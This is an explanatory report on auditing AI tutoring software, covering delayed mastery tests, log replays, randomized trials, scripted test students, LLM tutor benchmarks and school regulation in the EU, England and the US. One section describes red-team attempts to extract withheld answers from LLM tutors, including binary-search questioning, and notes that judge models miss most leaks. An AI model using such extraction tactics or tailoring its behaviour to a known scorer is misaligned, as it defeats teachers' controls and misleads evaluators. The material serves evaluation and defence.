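Outsiders can't tell how much Alpha's software teaches, partly because the company holds most of the data. A district, a researcher or a vendor could find out with an audit, which checks what a tutor's decisions increase and whether learning increases with it. A full audit has six steps, and a school can do some of them without the vendor's help.

### Write down the objective in force

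The auditor first lists the decisions that shape a student's practice and finds out what each one depends on. The last column gives invented findings for Lena's tutor.

| Decision | Where to look | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lena moves to the next skill | Code and settings | Three right answers in a row |
| The tutor picks a problem | Code or training reward | Her predicted chance of a right answer |
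| The company keeps a new version | Records of experiments | Students who return after seven days |
| The teacher gives credit | Dashboard and grading policy | 30 minutes a week |
| The district renews | Contract | Share of students who log in |

If the company's stated aim is lasting understanding of algebra, the auditor can report that none of the five decisions measures it.

Records of experiments are especially useful when two measures favor different versions of the tutor. Suppose a company ran 40 experiments that recorded both weekly minutes of use and scores on a later test. In 30 of them, the same version did better on both measures, so the company's choice doesn't show which one it was optimizing. In the other ten, the company kept the version with more minutes nine times. It is then probably optimizing for minutes, although it could reply that the differences in test scores were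 too small to trust.

This step can miss unwritten decisions and features that no metric covers. For those, the SCALE Initiative suggests asking which conditions of effective human tutoring a product reproduces, which it changes and which it drops. Written rules also don't show how students respond to them, so the next step uses students' answers.

### Replay the logs and plot learning curves

A replay takes the answers students have already given and calculates when a different mastery rule would have let each student move on. It requires every answer in order, with its time, its skill, any hints used and an anonymous student number. In their study of mastery cutoffs, Meng and colleagues score each cutoff with a formula:

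U = H − a × N − c × (1 − C)

H is the share of correct answers among the first five a student gives after passing. N is the number of problems students needed to pass, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. C is the share of student-skill pairs that reached the cutoff. The weights a and c express how much a school minds extra practice and students who never pass, respectively.

Suppose a lenient cutoff gives H = 0.75, N = 0.3 and C = 0.9, and a strict one gives H = 0.85, N = 0.7 and C = 0.6. If the weights a and c are both 0.05, the strict cutoff scores higher, at 0.795 against 0.73. If a is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the lenient cutoff scores higher, at 0.64 against 0.51. The school therefore has to set the weights before anyone can say which cutoff is better.

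A strict cutoff can also look better only because fewer weak students reach it. Suppose 60 strong students get 90 percent of later questions right and 40 weak ones get 50 percent right. If everyone passes, the average is 74 percent. If a stricter rule passes 55 strong students and five weak ones, the average rises to 87 percent, though nobody has learned more. One safeguard is to calculate the lowest and highest possible averages for all 100 students. The average would be 52 percent if the 40 who didn't pass got every later question wrong, and 92 percent if they got every one right. That range is too wide for the replay to show whether the stricter rule is better.

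An auditor can use the same logs to plot a learning curve, which shows the error rate on students' first problem on a skill, their second, and so on. A falling curve suggests that practice is helping. A low, flat curve suggests over-practice, as with the rectangle problems in the 2007 geometry study. A high, flat curve suggests that students are stuck, or that the tutor is treating several skills as one.

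Students who leave can distort the curve. Suppose half the class makes errors on 40, 30 and 20 percent of the first three problems and then moves on. The other half makes errors on 80, 75, 70 and 65 percent of the first four. The average error rate falls from 60 to 45 percent over three problems, then rises to 65 percent on the fourth, although every student was improving. Plotting separate curves for students who did the same number of problems avoids this.

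Even a good curve shows only performance with the tutor, and Lena's shortcut for equations would produce an excellent one.

### Test mastery two weeks later

The most informative step is to test students later, on paper and without help. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 student-skill pairs at random from a district's fall practice, 700 of which the tutor had marked as mastered. Two weeks after each student last practiced the skill, the auditor gives her three questions that differ slightly from those she practiced, such as 5 + 3x = 20 instead of 3x + 5 = 20. She passes if she gets at least two right.

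Of the 700 pairs, 420 pass, which confirms 60 percent of the mastery decisions. If the tutor uses BKT with a cutoff of 0.95, at least 95 percent of these students should know the skill. A student who knows it and slips on one question in ten will get at least two of three right 97 percent of the time. About 92 percent of the pairs, or 646, should therefore have passed.

The auditor also tests the other 300 pairs, because the tutor can be wrong about those too.

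| | Passed the paper test | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared mastered | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Not declared mastered | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

The dashboard shows 70 percent mastery, but the paper test shows 51 percent. The tutor had passed 280 of the 490 pairs that failed the test (57 percent) and had not yet passed 90 of the 510 that succeeded (18 percent).

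The 300 pairs also need different remedies. Suppose that in 120 of them the student had done more than ten problems without reaching mastery, and that the student passes the test in only 18 of these. Most of those students need someone to explain the skill. The student had quit early in another 110 pairs and passes in 44 of them. The teacher had moved the class on in the last 70, and the student passes in 28. Many students in these two groups already knew the skill, so more practice would have wasted their time.

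To find out why 280 mastery decisions failed, the auditor could test another random sample the day after practice. If 80 percent pass then and 60 percent pass after two weeks, forgetting explains about half of the failures, and spaced reviews should help. The other half would have failed even the next day, which points to lucky guesses, copied answers or a shortcut that works only on the tutor's own questions.

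None of this shows how much the tutor taught, because some students knew the skill before they began. To measure the tutor's effect, the district could randomly assign some students to practice a different skill, as in the Hamilton County experiment. If 45 percent of those students pass the same test, practice raised the pass rate by only 6 points, from 45 to 51 percent.

With 700 independent results, the margin of error on the 60 percent is about 4 points, and with 50 it is about 14. The margin is wider if the same students supply several results each. Absent students and lessons taught between practice and test can bias the result. The questions that ALEKS sometimes sets on mastered topics are a simpler version of this check.

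### Switch a feature off at random

To find out what a streak counter or hint button does, the auditor has the vendor switch it off for a random half of students. All students, including those who stopped using the program, then take the same delayed test. Recording dashboard figures, such as minutes of use, also helps. If students without the streak counter spend 15 percent fewer minutes in the program but score the same on the test, the counter was increasing usage without measurably improving learning.

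Such tests need many students. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a common rule of thumb is

students per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires about 400 students per group, and detecting one of 0.1 SD requires about 1,600. If the school has to assign whole classes, it needs more students, because classmates tend to have similar scores. With 25 students per class and 10 percent of the variation in scores lying between classes, detecting the 0.2 SD effect requires 1,360 students per group, or about 54 classes.

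A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that a feature is useless. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) show in *StudentBench* how to support a claim of no difference. They randomly assigned people to spend an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and analyzed results from 2,383 of them. Before and after the hour, participants took tests modeled on the GRE, an American graduate admission exam. Former exam writers created new questions, and the tutors never saw the final test.

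The AI group gained 6.15 percentage points more than the video group and 0.58 points less than the human-tutored group. The researchers had decided to call AI and human tutoring equivalent if the plausible range for their difference lay within 4.09 points either way. The range was −2.18 to 1.03, which met this standard. The 4.09-point limit is generous, since a tutor could lose two-thirds of the 6.15-point benefit and still fall within it, but the actual range rules out a loss that large. The test came right after the lesson, so it didn't measure what people remembered two weeks later.

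The same study shows why a comparison group matters when calculating costs. Northcutt and colleagues put human tutoring at $4.81 per percentage point gained, assuming $75 an hour. That implies a gain of about 15.6 points. But people who watched unrelated videos improved too, and those with human tutors gained only about 7 points more. The cost of each extra point was therefore closer to $11.

Schools don't have to build the tools for such experiments themselves. ASSISTments opened its platform to outside researchers through a service called E-TRIALS, and Carnegie Learning released UpGrade, free software for running experiments in other programs. StudentBench's data and code are also public.

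### Look at the worst-off students

If a class of 25 averages 12 minutes of practice each evening, every student might be practicing for 12 minutes, or five might be practicing for an hour and the rest not at all. An auditor should therefore list the longest runs of problems on one skill, the most hours worked after school and the most breaks missed. One percent of 1,000 pairs is only ten, so percentages would be unreliable, but someone could read every log and talk to every student.

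The auditor also compares groups, for example by earlier grades, home language or disability. Meng and colleagues tested minimum standards for these comparisons. In one version, at least 40 percent of records from the weakest quarter of students had to reach the mastery cutoff, and the rate for the strongest quarter could be at most 1.5 times as high. A vendor could meet that standard by lowering the cutoff until everyone passes, so the auditor should also compare delayed test results by group. The tutor is failing the weakest students, who rely on it most, if the delayed test confirms its mastery decisions for 35 percent of the weakest quarter and 80 percent of the strongest.

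Logs don't record distress, so a school could ask students one or two anonymous questions on randomly chosen days, such as whether practice had made them anxious or kept them up late. It should also ask families who have left. Some students will still hide how they feel, and work done on paper at home won't appear in the log.

### Run scripted students

The last step is to create test accounts and have small programs answer the problems according to fixed rules.

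| Script | What it does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Picks an option at random | The tutor declares mastery |
| Hint copier | Opens the last hint and types the answer | Mastery rises |
| Non-learner | Always adds the tops and bottoms of fractions | Fifty similar problems and no alert |
| Shortcut user | Applies Lena's rule for 3x + 5 = 20 | Mastery without ever seeing 5 + 3x = 20 |
| Expert who slips | Answers 90 percent correctly | Dozens of extra problems |

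The auditor runs each script many times and counts how often the tutor responds badly. If the tutor passes students after three right answers in a row, about 79 percent of those guessing between two options will pass within 20 problems, compared with about 20 percent of those guessing among four. A vendor could use these figures to decide which questions need a typed answer.

These scripts don't have to resemble real students. The auditor knows that the guessing script has learned nothing, so every skill the tutor marks as mastered is an error. But scripts only test tricks that somebody thought of, and they don't show how the tutor responds when students get bored or ask a friend for help. The auditor should also keep them out of real classes, where they would distort the teacher's dashboard and the data used to fit the tutor.

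### Benchmarks for tutors that converse

A tutor built on a language model can respond to the same student in thousands of ways, so researchers test it on standard collections of conversations. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim et al., 2025) contains seven tasks. Some test whether the model can solve a problem, judge a student's solution or find the first mistake in it. In others, the model writes the teacher's next message, and a small scoring model compares it with what a human teacher wrote. The researchers trained the scoring model to rate hints and guiding questions above messages that give away the answer.

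The benchmark shows that solving problems and teaching are different abilities. One model specialized in mathematics solved 88 percent of the word problems, but the scoring model rated its messages above the teacher's only 6 percent of the time. The researchers suggest using the benchmark to decide which models to study with real people, which seems like the right use for it.

A good score for one message doesn't guarantee a good conversation. When Macina and colleagues tested other models alongside EDUARDO, one 14-billion-parameter model's messages beat the human teacher's 70 percent of the time. In full conversations on a different set of problems, the same model almost always gave away the solution.

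According to *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), the major benchmarks reward similar behaviors, such as withholding the answer, pointing to the specific mistake and asking a question the student must answer. But a student sometimes needs an explanation, and sometimes needs to be left alone with a harder problem. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, describes TutorMoments, which tests whether a tutor can tell these situations apart.

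Experienced teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions with American students in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when the human tutor should have made the work easier (scaffolding) or demanded more thinking (pushing for rigor). A program cuts the transcript at one of these moments, and a language model takes over as tutor for three messages while another model plays the student. A third model then scores whether the tutor made the appropriate move without helping too much.

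In the first results, models told only to tutor well helped too much. Claude Opus 4.8 pushed for rigor appropriately in 21 percent of the moments that called for it, and GPT-5.5 in 5 percent. When the prompt explained the trade-off being scored, the figures rose to 83 and 53 percent. An auditor should therefore test the product with the prompt that students actually get, because little can be learned from the name of the underlying model.

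The human tutors scored 18 percent on rigor, but this doesn't mean AI tutors are better. *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the research institute that leads the project, explains that the teachers looked specifically for moments when tutoring could have gone better. It also stresses that the scores measure what the tutor does, not what anyone learns.

The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. The scoring model missed about 45 percent of the pushes for rigor that teachers had noted. In EDUARDO's rerun of 100 of the moments with a different simulated student and scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48 percent on rigor with a plain prompt, compared with 21 percent in the original evaluation. With the fuller prompt, it led the other models on rigor in both evaluations, so the rankings may be more reliable than the percentages.

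A deeper problem is that there is little evidence on which tutoring moves help most, as Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Use and Effectiveness of Math Tutoring Practices*. Some of them also worked on TutorMoments.

### How to test for leaked answers

Answer leakage is easier to define than good teaching, but still hard to measure. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) counts it as a leak when a tutor, without authorization, gives the answer, gives the decisive calculation, or narrows the choices so far that the student no longer works out the key step. The same sentence can be a leak in one lesson and acceptable in another where the teacher has allowed worked solutions.

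Kadir's system makes each decision traceable. Before the tutor replies, the system chooses one of five levels of help, from asking for the student's next step to showing a full solution. A language model drafts the reply. Fixed rules then check the draft against the chosen level, and a second language model can check it against the whole conversation. If the draft fails either check, the student gets a preset message instead. The log keeps the draft, the reasons for the decision and the final message, so an auditor can see which part of the system went wrong.

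For the main test, Kadir fixed the plan in advance and ran 480 attempts to extract answers to 40 new problems. In one kind of attack, the student asks whether the answer is above 50, then above 25, and so on. Seven questions are enough to find any whole number from 1 to 100, though no single reply states it. A panel of three language models judged that the drafts leaked the answer in 42 of the 480 attempts and the final messages in 8. Four of the 8 came from this kind of attack.

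The improvement looks smaller when people do the judging. Three human raters examined a sample of the conversations, and a majority of them found leaks in 27 percent of the drafts and 13 percent of the final messages. The panel of three models had caught only about 5 of the 48 leaks the raters identified. The models also gave very different results, flagging 275, 41 and 16 of the same 480 sets of drafts. A vendor could therefore report a leakage rate of 57 percent or 3 percent for the same tutor, depending on which model it chose as the judge.

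An auditor can correct for a weak judge if people have checked a sample of its decisions. Write s for the share of real leaks it catches and f for the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

For Kadir's panel, s was about 0.10 and f about 0.01. If it flagged 2 percent of a tutor's conversations, the true rate would be about 10 percent, and if it flagged 3 percent, about 20 percent. This correction is too sensitive to rely on, and it would be better to have two teachers read a random sample of real conversations.

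Fixed rules have a different weakness. After Kadir revised them to fit one set of 200 test messages, they classified every message in that set correctly but caught none of the leaks in a new set with disguised answers.

Preventing leaks can also make a tutor less useful. In an earlier test, the strictest version eliminated the leaks the panel could see, but it replaced 581 of 599 drafts with preset messages. The human raters also found the controlled tutor less helpful. Kadir didn't measure learning, so it isn't clear whether students would be better off.

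### Whether simulated students resemble real ones

A simulated student that stands in for a real one needs to be realistic, unlike a scripted guesser. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic simulated students are, using nearly 2,000 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a mathematics platform. They gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with what the student actually wrote.

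GPT-4.1 played a student using almost the same instructions as the simulated student that trained TutorRL. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 2 percent of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8 percent of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in the whole conversation, GPT-4.1 reached only 19 percent. Models that relied on instructions alone also answered correctly too often and wrote too neatly. One wrote a full sentence with correct punctuation where the real student typed "yes".

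This test is stricter than an audit needs. Real students are unpredictable, so no model could match every mistake, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best possible score. For an audit, a simulated class would only need to make the usual mistakes about as often as a real one. But simulated students who answer correctly too often fail even that easier test, and they would make a poor tutor look good. The TutorMoments team also found that its simulated students learned unnaturally well, even though they could read the real student's whole transcript, so the team scores only the tutor.

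Other checks of simulated students are much weaker. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) compares simulated messages with real children's messages on 30 questions and reports an average similarity of 0.449, where 1 means identical meaning. That score shows little more than the simulated child staying on topic. Until simulations improve, they are best used to find a tutor's faults before real students encounter them.

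### Cost, testing time and privacy

Vendors and schools can object that studies with real students are expensive and slow, and MathTutorBench gives this as a reason for using automatic tests. The delayed test takes fairly little time, though. If each student is tested on five skills, 1,000 student-skill pairs require 200 students, each answering 15 questions in about 20 minutes. A student who uses the tutor for half an hour a week spends about 18 hours on it in a school year, so the test adds about 2 percent to that time. Marking 3,000 short answers at ten seconds each takes a little over eight hours. Randomized experiments cost more, and small districts would have to share them.

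Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for conversations. Before releasing its 462 transcripts, the TutorMoments team used a language model to remove identifying details. In a check on 50 other transcripts, the model found 99.7 percent of direct identifiers, such as names, but only 93 percent of indirect clues, such as places. An auditor should therefore restrict access to conversations and publish only totals. Most of the other steps need only answers and times, and a vendor could run the auditor's code on its own servers and return the results.

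Tutoring transcripts can be shared carefully. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026) describes an open collection of 4,654 mathematics tutoring transcripts from a nonprofit that serves low-income students.

Vendors can refuse to share their code, logs and experiments, and whether a school can insist depends on its contract and the law. But a school can run the delayed test on paper using only the dashboard's list of mastered skills. If the results are poor, it has a good reason to demand the code, logs and experiments too.

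### When the audit becomes the target

A company that expects an audit will start to optimize for it. TutorMoments shows how easily this can happen, since adding a few sentences about the scoring to GPT-5.5's prompt raised its rigor score more than tenfold. Most of the prompted models responded largely by asking students to justify their answers, while human tutors used a wider range of moves and more often let students work alone.

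Delayed tests are harder to exploit because students have to solve new problems without the software. A vendor could still drill the likely question types in the week before the test. The auditor can make this difficult by writing new questions each time, choosing students and skills at random, and keeping those choices secret until the day of the test. Every few years, a different team could give a sample of students a test in another format, such as longer written problems. If scores have risen on the usual test but not on the other one, the usual test needs replacing.

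## Who can require evidence of learning

Regulators, education departments, charter boards and districts can set requirements for the company or school that provides a tutoring system. Most of these concern safety, accuracy or curriculum, and few concern whether students learn.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended law, lists four such uses in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should get, and detecting cheating during tests. The item on learning outcomes includes systems that use the results to steer a student's learning, which seems to describe Lena's tutor.

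The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this item to evaluations that count toward a final grade, a qualification or a similar decision. It would generally not cover adaptive exercises, tutoring feedback or progress dashboards. Lena's tutor could then decide that she has mastered equations, and choose all her problems, without being high-risk. It would become high-risk if it also wrote end-of-unit reports that her teacher used for grades. A program that places new students in beginner or advanced classes would also be high-risk.

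Classification depends on the vendor's intended purpose, so a vendor could avoid the duties by selling its tutor for practice only. A school that then used the mastery percentages for report cards might take on the duties itself, because the Act treats anyone who repurposes a system in this way as its provider. The guidelines are still a draft. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

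*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) summarizes the duties of companies that sell high-risk systems and schools that use them. The company must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must check the system against these requirements before selling it, register it in an EU database and monitor it afterwards. The school must use the system correctly, train its staff, oversee the system and keep logs. Some schools may also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

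None of these duties requires a company to show that students learn more with the tutor than without it. The accuracy requirement comes closest, because a delayed paper test could show that a tutor's mastery decisions are inaccurate. But the company states which measure of accuracy it uses, and it could choose how well the model predicts a student's next answer on the screen.

The duty to manage risks might also help regulators require evidence of learning. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* warns that badly designed systems may violate the right to education. A regulator could argue that a tutoring system violates this right if it keeps a child on one skill for weeks, but nobody can test that argument until the duties apply.

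The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk educational systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

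### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. For example, according to Biometric Update, software may detect that a person is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy.

European schools may not use the kind of software that classified a former Alpha student as sad unless they have a medical or safety reason. But tutoring software may still use Lena's wrong answers and rapid clicks to infer that she is frustrated, because answers and clicks generally aren't biometric data. A camera that records only where she is looking may also be legal, so the ban might not protect a student who loses points for looking away to think.

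### England's product standards

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (current version 19 January 2026) sets out what AI products should do to count as safe for schools. The guidance is not itself binding, but it refers to several laws that bind companies. It covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a tutor that sets fixed exercises and moves students on after three correct answers in a row.

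The section on cognitive development addresses answer leakage. A tutor should begin with hints, ask the student to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also tell teachers how often students ask it to do the work for them, for instance by clicking a button that reveals the answer. Lena's teacher would then see that she had revealed 15 of 20 solutions, while an ordinary dashboard might show only 20 finished problems. It is unclear what counts as a genuine attempt, since Lena could type any number and click again. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* describes a joint project with the department to illustrate the standards with practical examples.

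The rules on manipulation would affect many features companies use to motivate students. A product shouldn't flatter students, make them feel guilty, tell them that their classmates have already finished, or threaten them with loss or punishment. It may award a completion badge, but not anything with real-world value. Designers also shouldn't prolong sessions to increase engagement or revenue. A streak that disappears after one missed day is hard to reconcile with the rule against threatening loss. A product that paid students cash for finishing lessons would clearly break the rule on rewards, but the standards apply to products and don't stop a school from running its own prize scheme.

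To limit emotional harm, products should avoid human-like characters and phrases such as "I think", except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. They should have time limits that only staff can override. Products should also monitor for signs of distress, such as a jump in use at night, and alert the staff member responsible for child protection.

Scooter, the puppy character that showed anger when students gamed the tutor, would probably break several of these rules if a company rebuilt it with generative AI. Students in Quezon City believed that Scooter cared about them, which is the kind of attachment the department wants to prevent.

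Most of the standards prescribe how a tutor should behave but do not address whether students learn from it. The education secretary said in a speech published by the Department for Education that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before receiving help. Trials only partly support this, since GPT Tutor withheld answers but did not raise test scores.

Two other provisions could do more to require evidence of learning. Suppliers should back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", and developers should publish a child-development impact plan that lists the outcomes they will measure and when they will review them. A plan that committed the developer to a paper test a month after practice would be very useful. But the developer chooses the outcomes and could choose student satisfaction instead. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*,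 suspects that many tools now in schools don't yet meet the new standards.

### Evidence tiers in American law

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on American schools, comes closer to requiring evidence of learning. It defines four tiers of evidence for a program.

| Tier | What a program needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-run experiment with a statistically significant benefit |
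| 2. Moderate | The same from a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment |
| 3. Promising | The same from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the program is likely to help, plus ongoing efforts to study its effects |

Federal money set aside for struggling schools has to go to programs in the top three evidence tiers. Some other federal funds can also go to programs in the fourth, and a district that pays with its own money can ignore the tiers.

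The tiers rank studies by how well they rule out other explanations, regardless of how much students learned. A large enough trial can reach the top tier with a gain of 0.06 SD. Even that tier doesn't require a delayed test, so a quiz right after the lesson would be enough. The law also accepts "other relevant outcomes" besides student outcomes, and a vendor could argue that engagement is one of them.

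A useless product can reach tier 3. In the earlier example of a program that taught nothing, students who reached the recommended dosage still gained 2.9 points more than the rest because more of them were highly motivated. With 1,000 students and a standard deviation of 15 points, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it would be statistically significant if the vendor pooled five such districts. Adjusting for September scores and family income might satisfy the law, but it wouldn't remove the difference in motivation.

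The law also requires only one favorable study, even if other studies find no difference. If a company ran 20 separate studies of a useless program, it would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one statistically significant benefit by luck.

Tier 4 doesn't require any results from the product itself. A company can cite research on mastery learning, explain how its tutor applies the idea, and start collecting data.

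### Charter boards and voucher offices

States can ask for evidence before a publicly funded school opens. Pennsylvania's education department rejected an application from Unbound Academy, Alpha's online charter affiliate. Serfaty and colleagues report that the department objected to the lack of teachers and called the teaching model "untested". It also found that the application did not show how the lessons would match the state's academic standards. A critic of the process explained to The Keystone that an applicant can amend its proposal, reapply and eventually appeal.

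Texas's education commissioner recommended Valenta Academy, a proposed charter school affiliated with Alpha, but the State Board of Education voted 10 to 3 in June 2025 to veto it. Keven Ellis, a Republican member, was skeptical of the gains Alpha claimed, according to The Texas Tribune.

Officials elsewhere had similar doubts. They often worried that Alpha had tested its model only on students from affluent families or with scholarships. In Utah, Alpha's leaders admitted that they hadn't checked the state's curriculum standards before applying. By spring 2026, Alpha had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved it.

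No one can gather evidence on a new model in public schools until a state allows it there, so refusing every untested proposal would keep out good ideas too. Arizona's approval of Unbound produced evidence, since Unbound had put its targets in its application and anyone could see how far its first-year results fell short. A state could approve a small pilot on the condition that the school tests students when they arrive and publishes the results.

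A charter school's board can also demand evidence from the school's software vendor, but it has less reason to if the vendor's owners are board members. At least two state boards objected to Alpha's plan to put MacKenzie Price and her husband, Andy, on a charter's board while the school paid their companies. The Prices acknowledged the conflict of interest and promised to correct it. Both were still on the Arizona school's board in June 2026.

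The Texas veto kept Alpha from running a charter school, but the software can still reach public school students through district pilots, which don't require a vote by the state board. Novaknown's *Texas Rejected Alpha's Charter* (2026) reports that state officials and Alpha affiliates approached at least 10 districts about pilots.

Alpha's private campuses also became eligible for Texas's new vouchers, which help families pay for private school. The state comptroller's office runs the program and checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for at least two years and gives an annual standardized test. The criteria don't include a minimum score or any evidence that the teaching model works. A spokesperson for the program told The Texas Tribune that the board's concerns about Alpha weren't relevant, because the office only checks whether a school meets the legal requirements.

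Within a year of the veto, Alpha had roughly quadrupled its number of Texas schools, to more than 30, and the program accepted most of them. Some of the accepted schools must have been less than two years old, so the program evidently didn't apply the two-year rule to each campus separately.

### What a district can write into a contract

Texas districts that use Alpha's software can demand evidence mainly through their contracts with the company. A contract can also include audit steps that none of the laws and standards above require.

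| Audit step | What existing rules provide | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Find the objective | EU documentation if the tutor is high-risk; an impact plan in England | A list of the tutor's decisions and the measure behind each one |
| Replay the logs | EU logs if the tutor is high-risk; English reports on time and requests for answers | Every answer, with times and hints, in a usable file |
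| Test mastery later | No requirement | A paper test after two weeks, with questions the vendor hasn't seen |
| Switch a feature off | No requirement, though tier 1 in the US needs an experiment | The right to switch features off for a random half of classes |
| Look at the worst-off students | EU risk management if the tutor is high-risk; distress alerts in England | Lists of the longest practice runs, and test results by group |
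| Run scripted students | Testing by the company itself | Test accounts for the district |

The contract also needs a pass mark that allows for chance. Suppose a vendor promises that a delayed test will confirm 80 percent of its mastery decisions, and the district checks 200 of them at random. Even if the true rate is exactly 80 percent, the result will fall below that almost half the time. If the district cancels only when the result is below 75 percent, it has about a 3 percent chance of dropping that vendor, and it will almost certainly drop one whose true rate is 65 percent.

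A vendor could reach the pass mark by making students practice much longer, so the contract should also limit the average number of problems per skill. The district still needs a comparison group to find out what the tutor taught.

Small districts may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Several districts could insist on the same clauses, or a state could require them as a condition of a grant.

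### The case against heavier rules

Large trials are too expensive for many small developers. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, a trial that randomly assigned classes of 25 would need about 5,400 students per group to detect a gain of 0.1 SD. A large publisher could run that trial, but a start-up with 3,000 users couldn't. A law requiring such a trial before sale might therefore protect the biggest companies from competition, including from better tutors. Similarly, the European Commission says it keeps its list of high-risk uses short to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems.

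Strict rules could also slow improvement. If a trial lasts a school year and takes months to analyze, its results may apply to a version the company has already replaced. If every change required new evidence, a company might put off fixing a confusing hint.

Auditing a tutoring system is more important than auditing a textbook because the system also controls when a student may stop. It is also easier because the system already records the data needed to check those decisions. These differences address critics' fair question of why software should face more scrutiny than textbooks or ordinary teaching, when a publisher can, for instance, sell worksheets of blocked practice without checking how much students remember a month later.

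Others would leave the judgment to families. The headline of Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* quotes the view that schools "need to be accountable to their customer". Parents notice when a child is miserable, and they can leave a private school more easily than a regulator can close one. But parents are less able to see whether a child is learning, as Jessica Lopez found when her daughters left Alpha's Brownsville campus.

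The objections about cost and delay apply mainly to large trials before sale. A 20-minute paper test on a sample of students is affordable for a small company, can be repeated when the software changes, and works just as well for a textbook.
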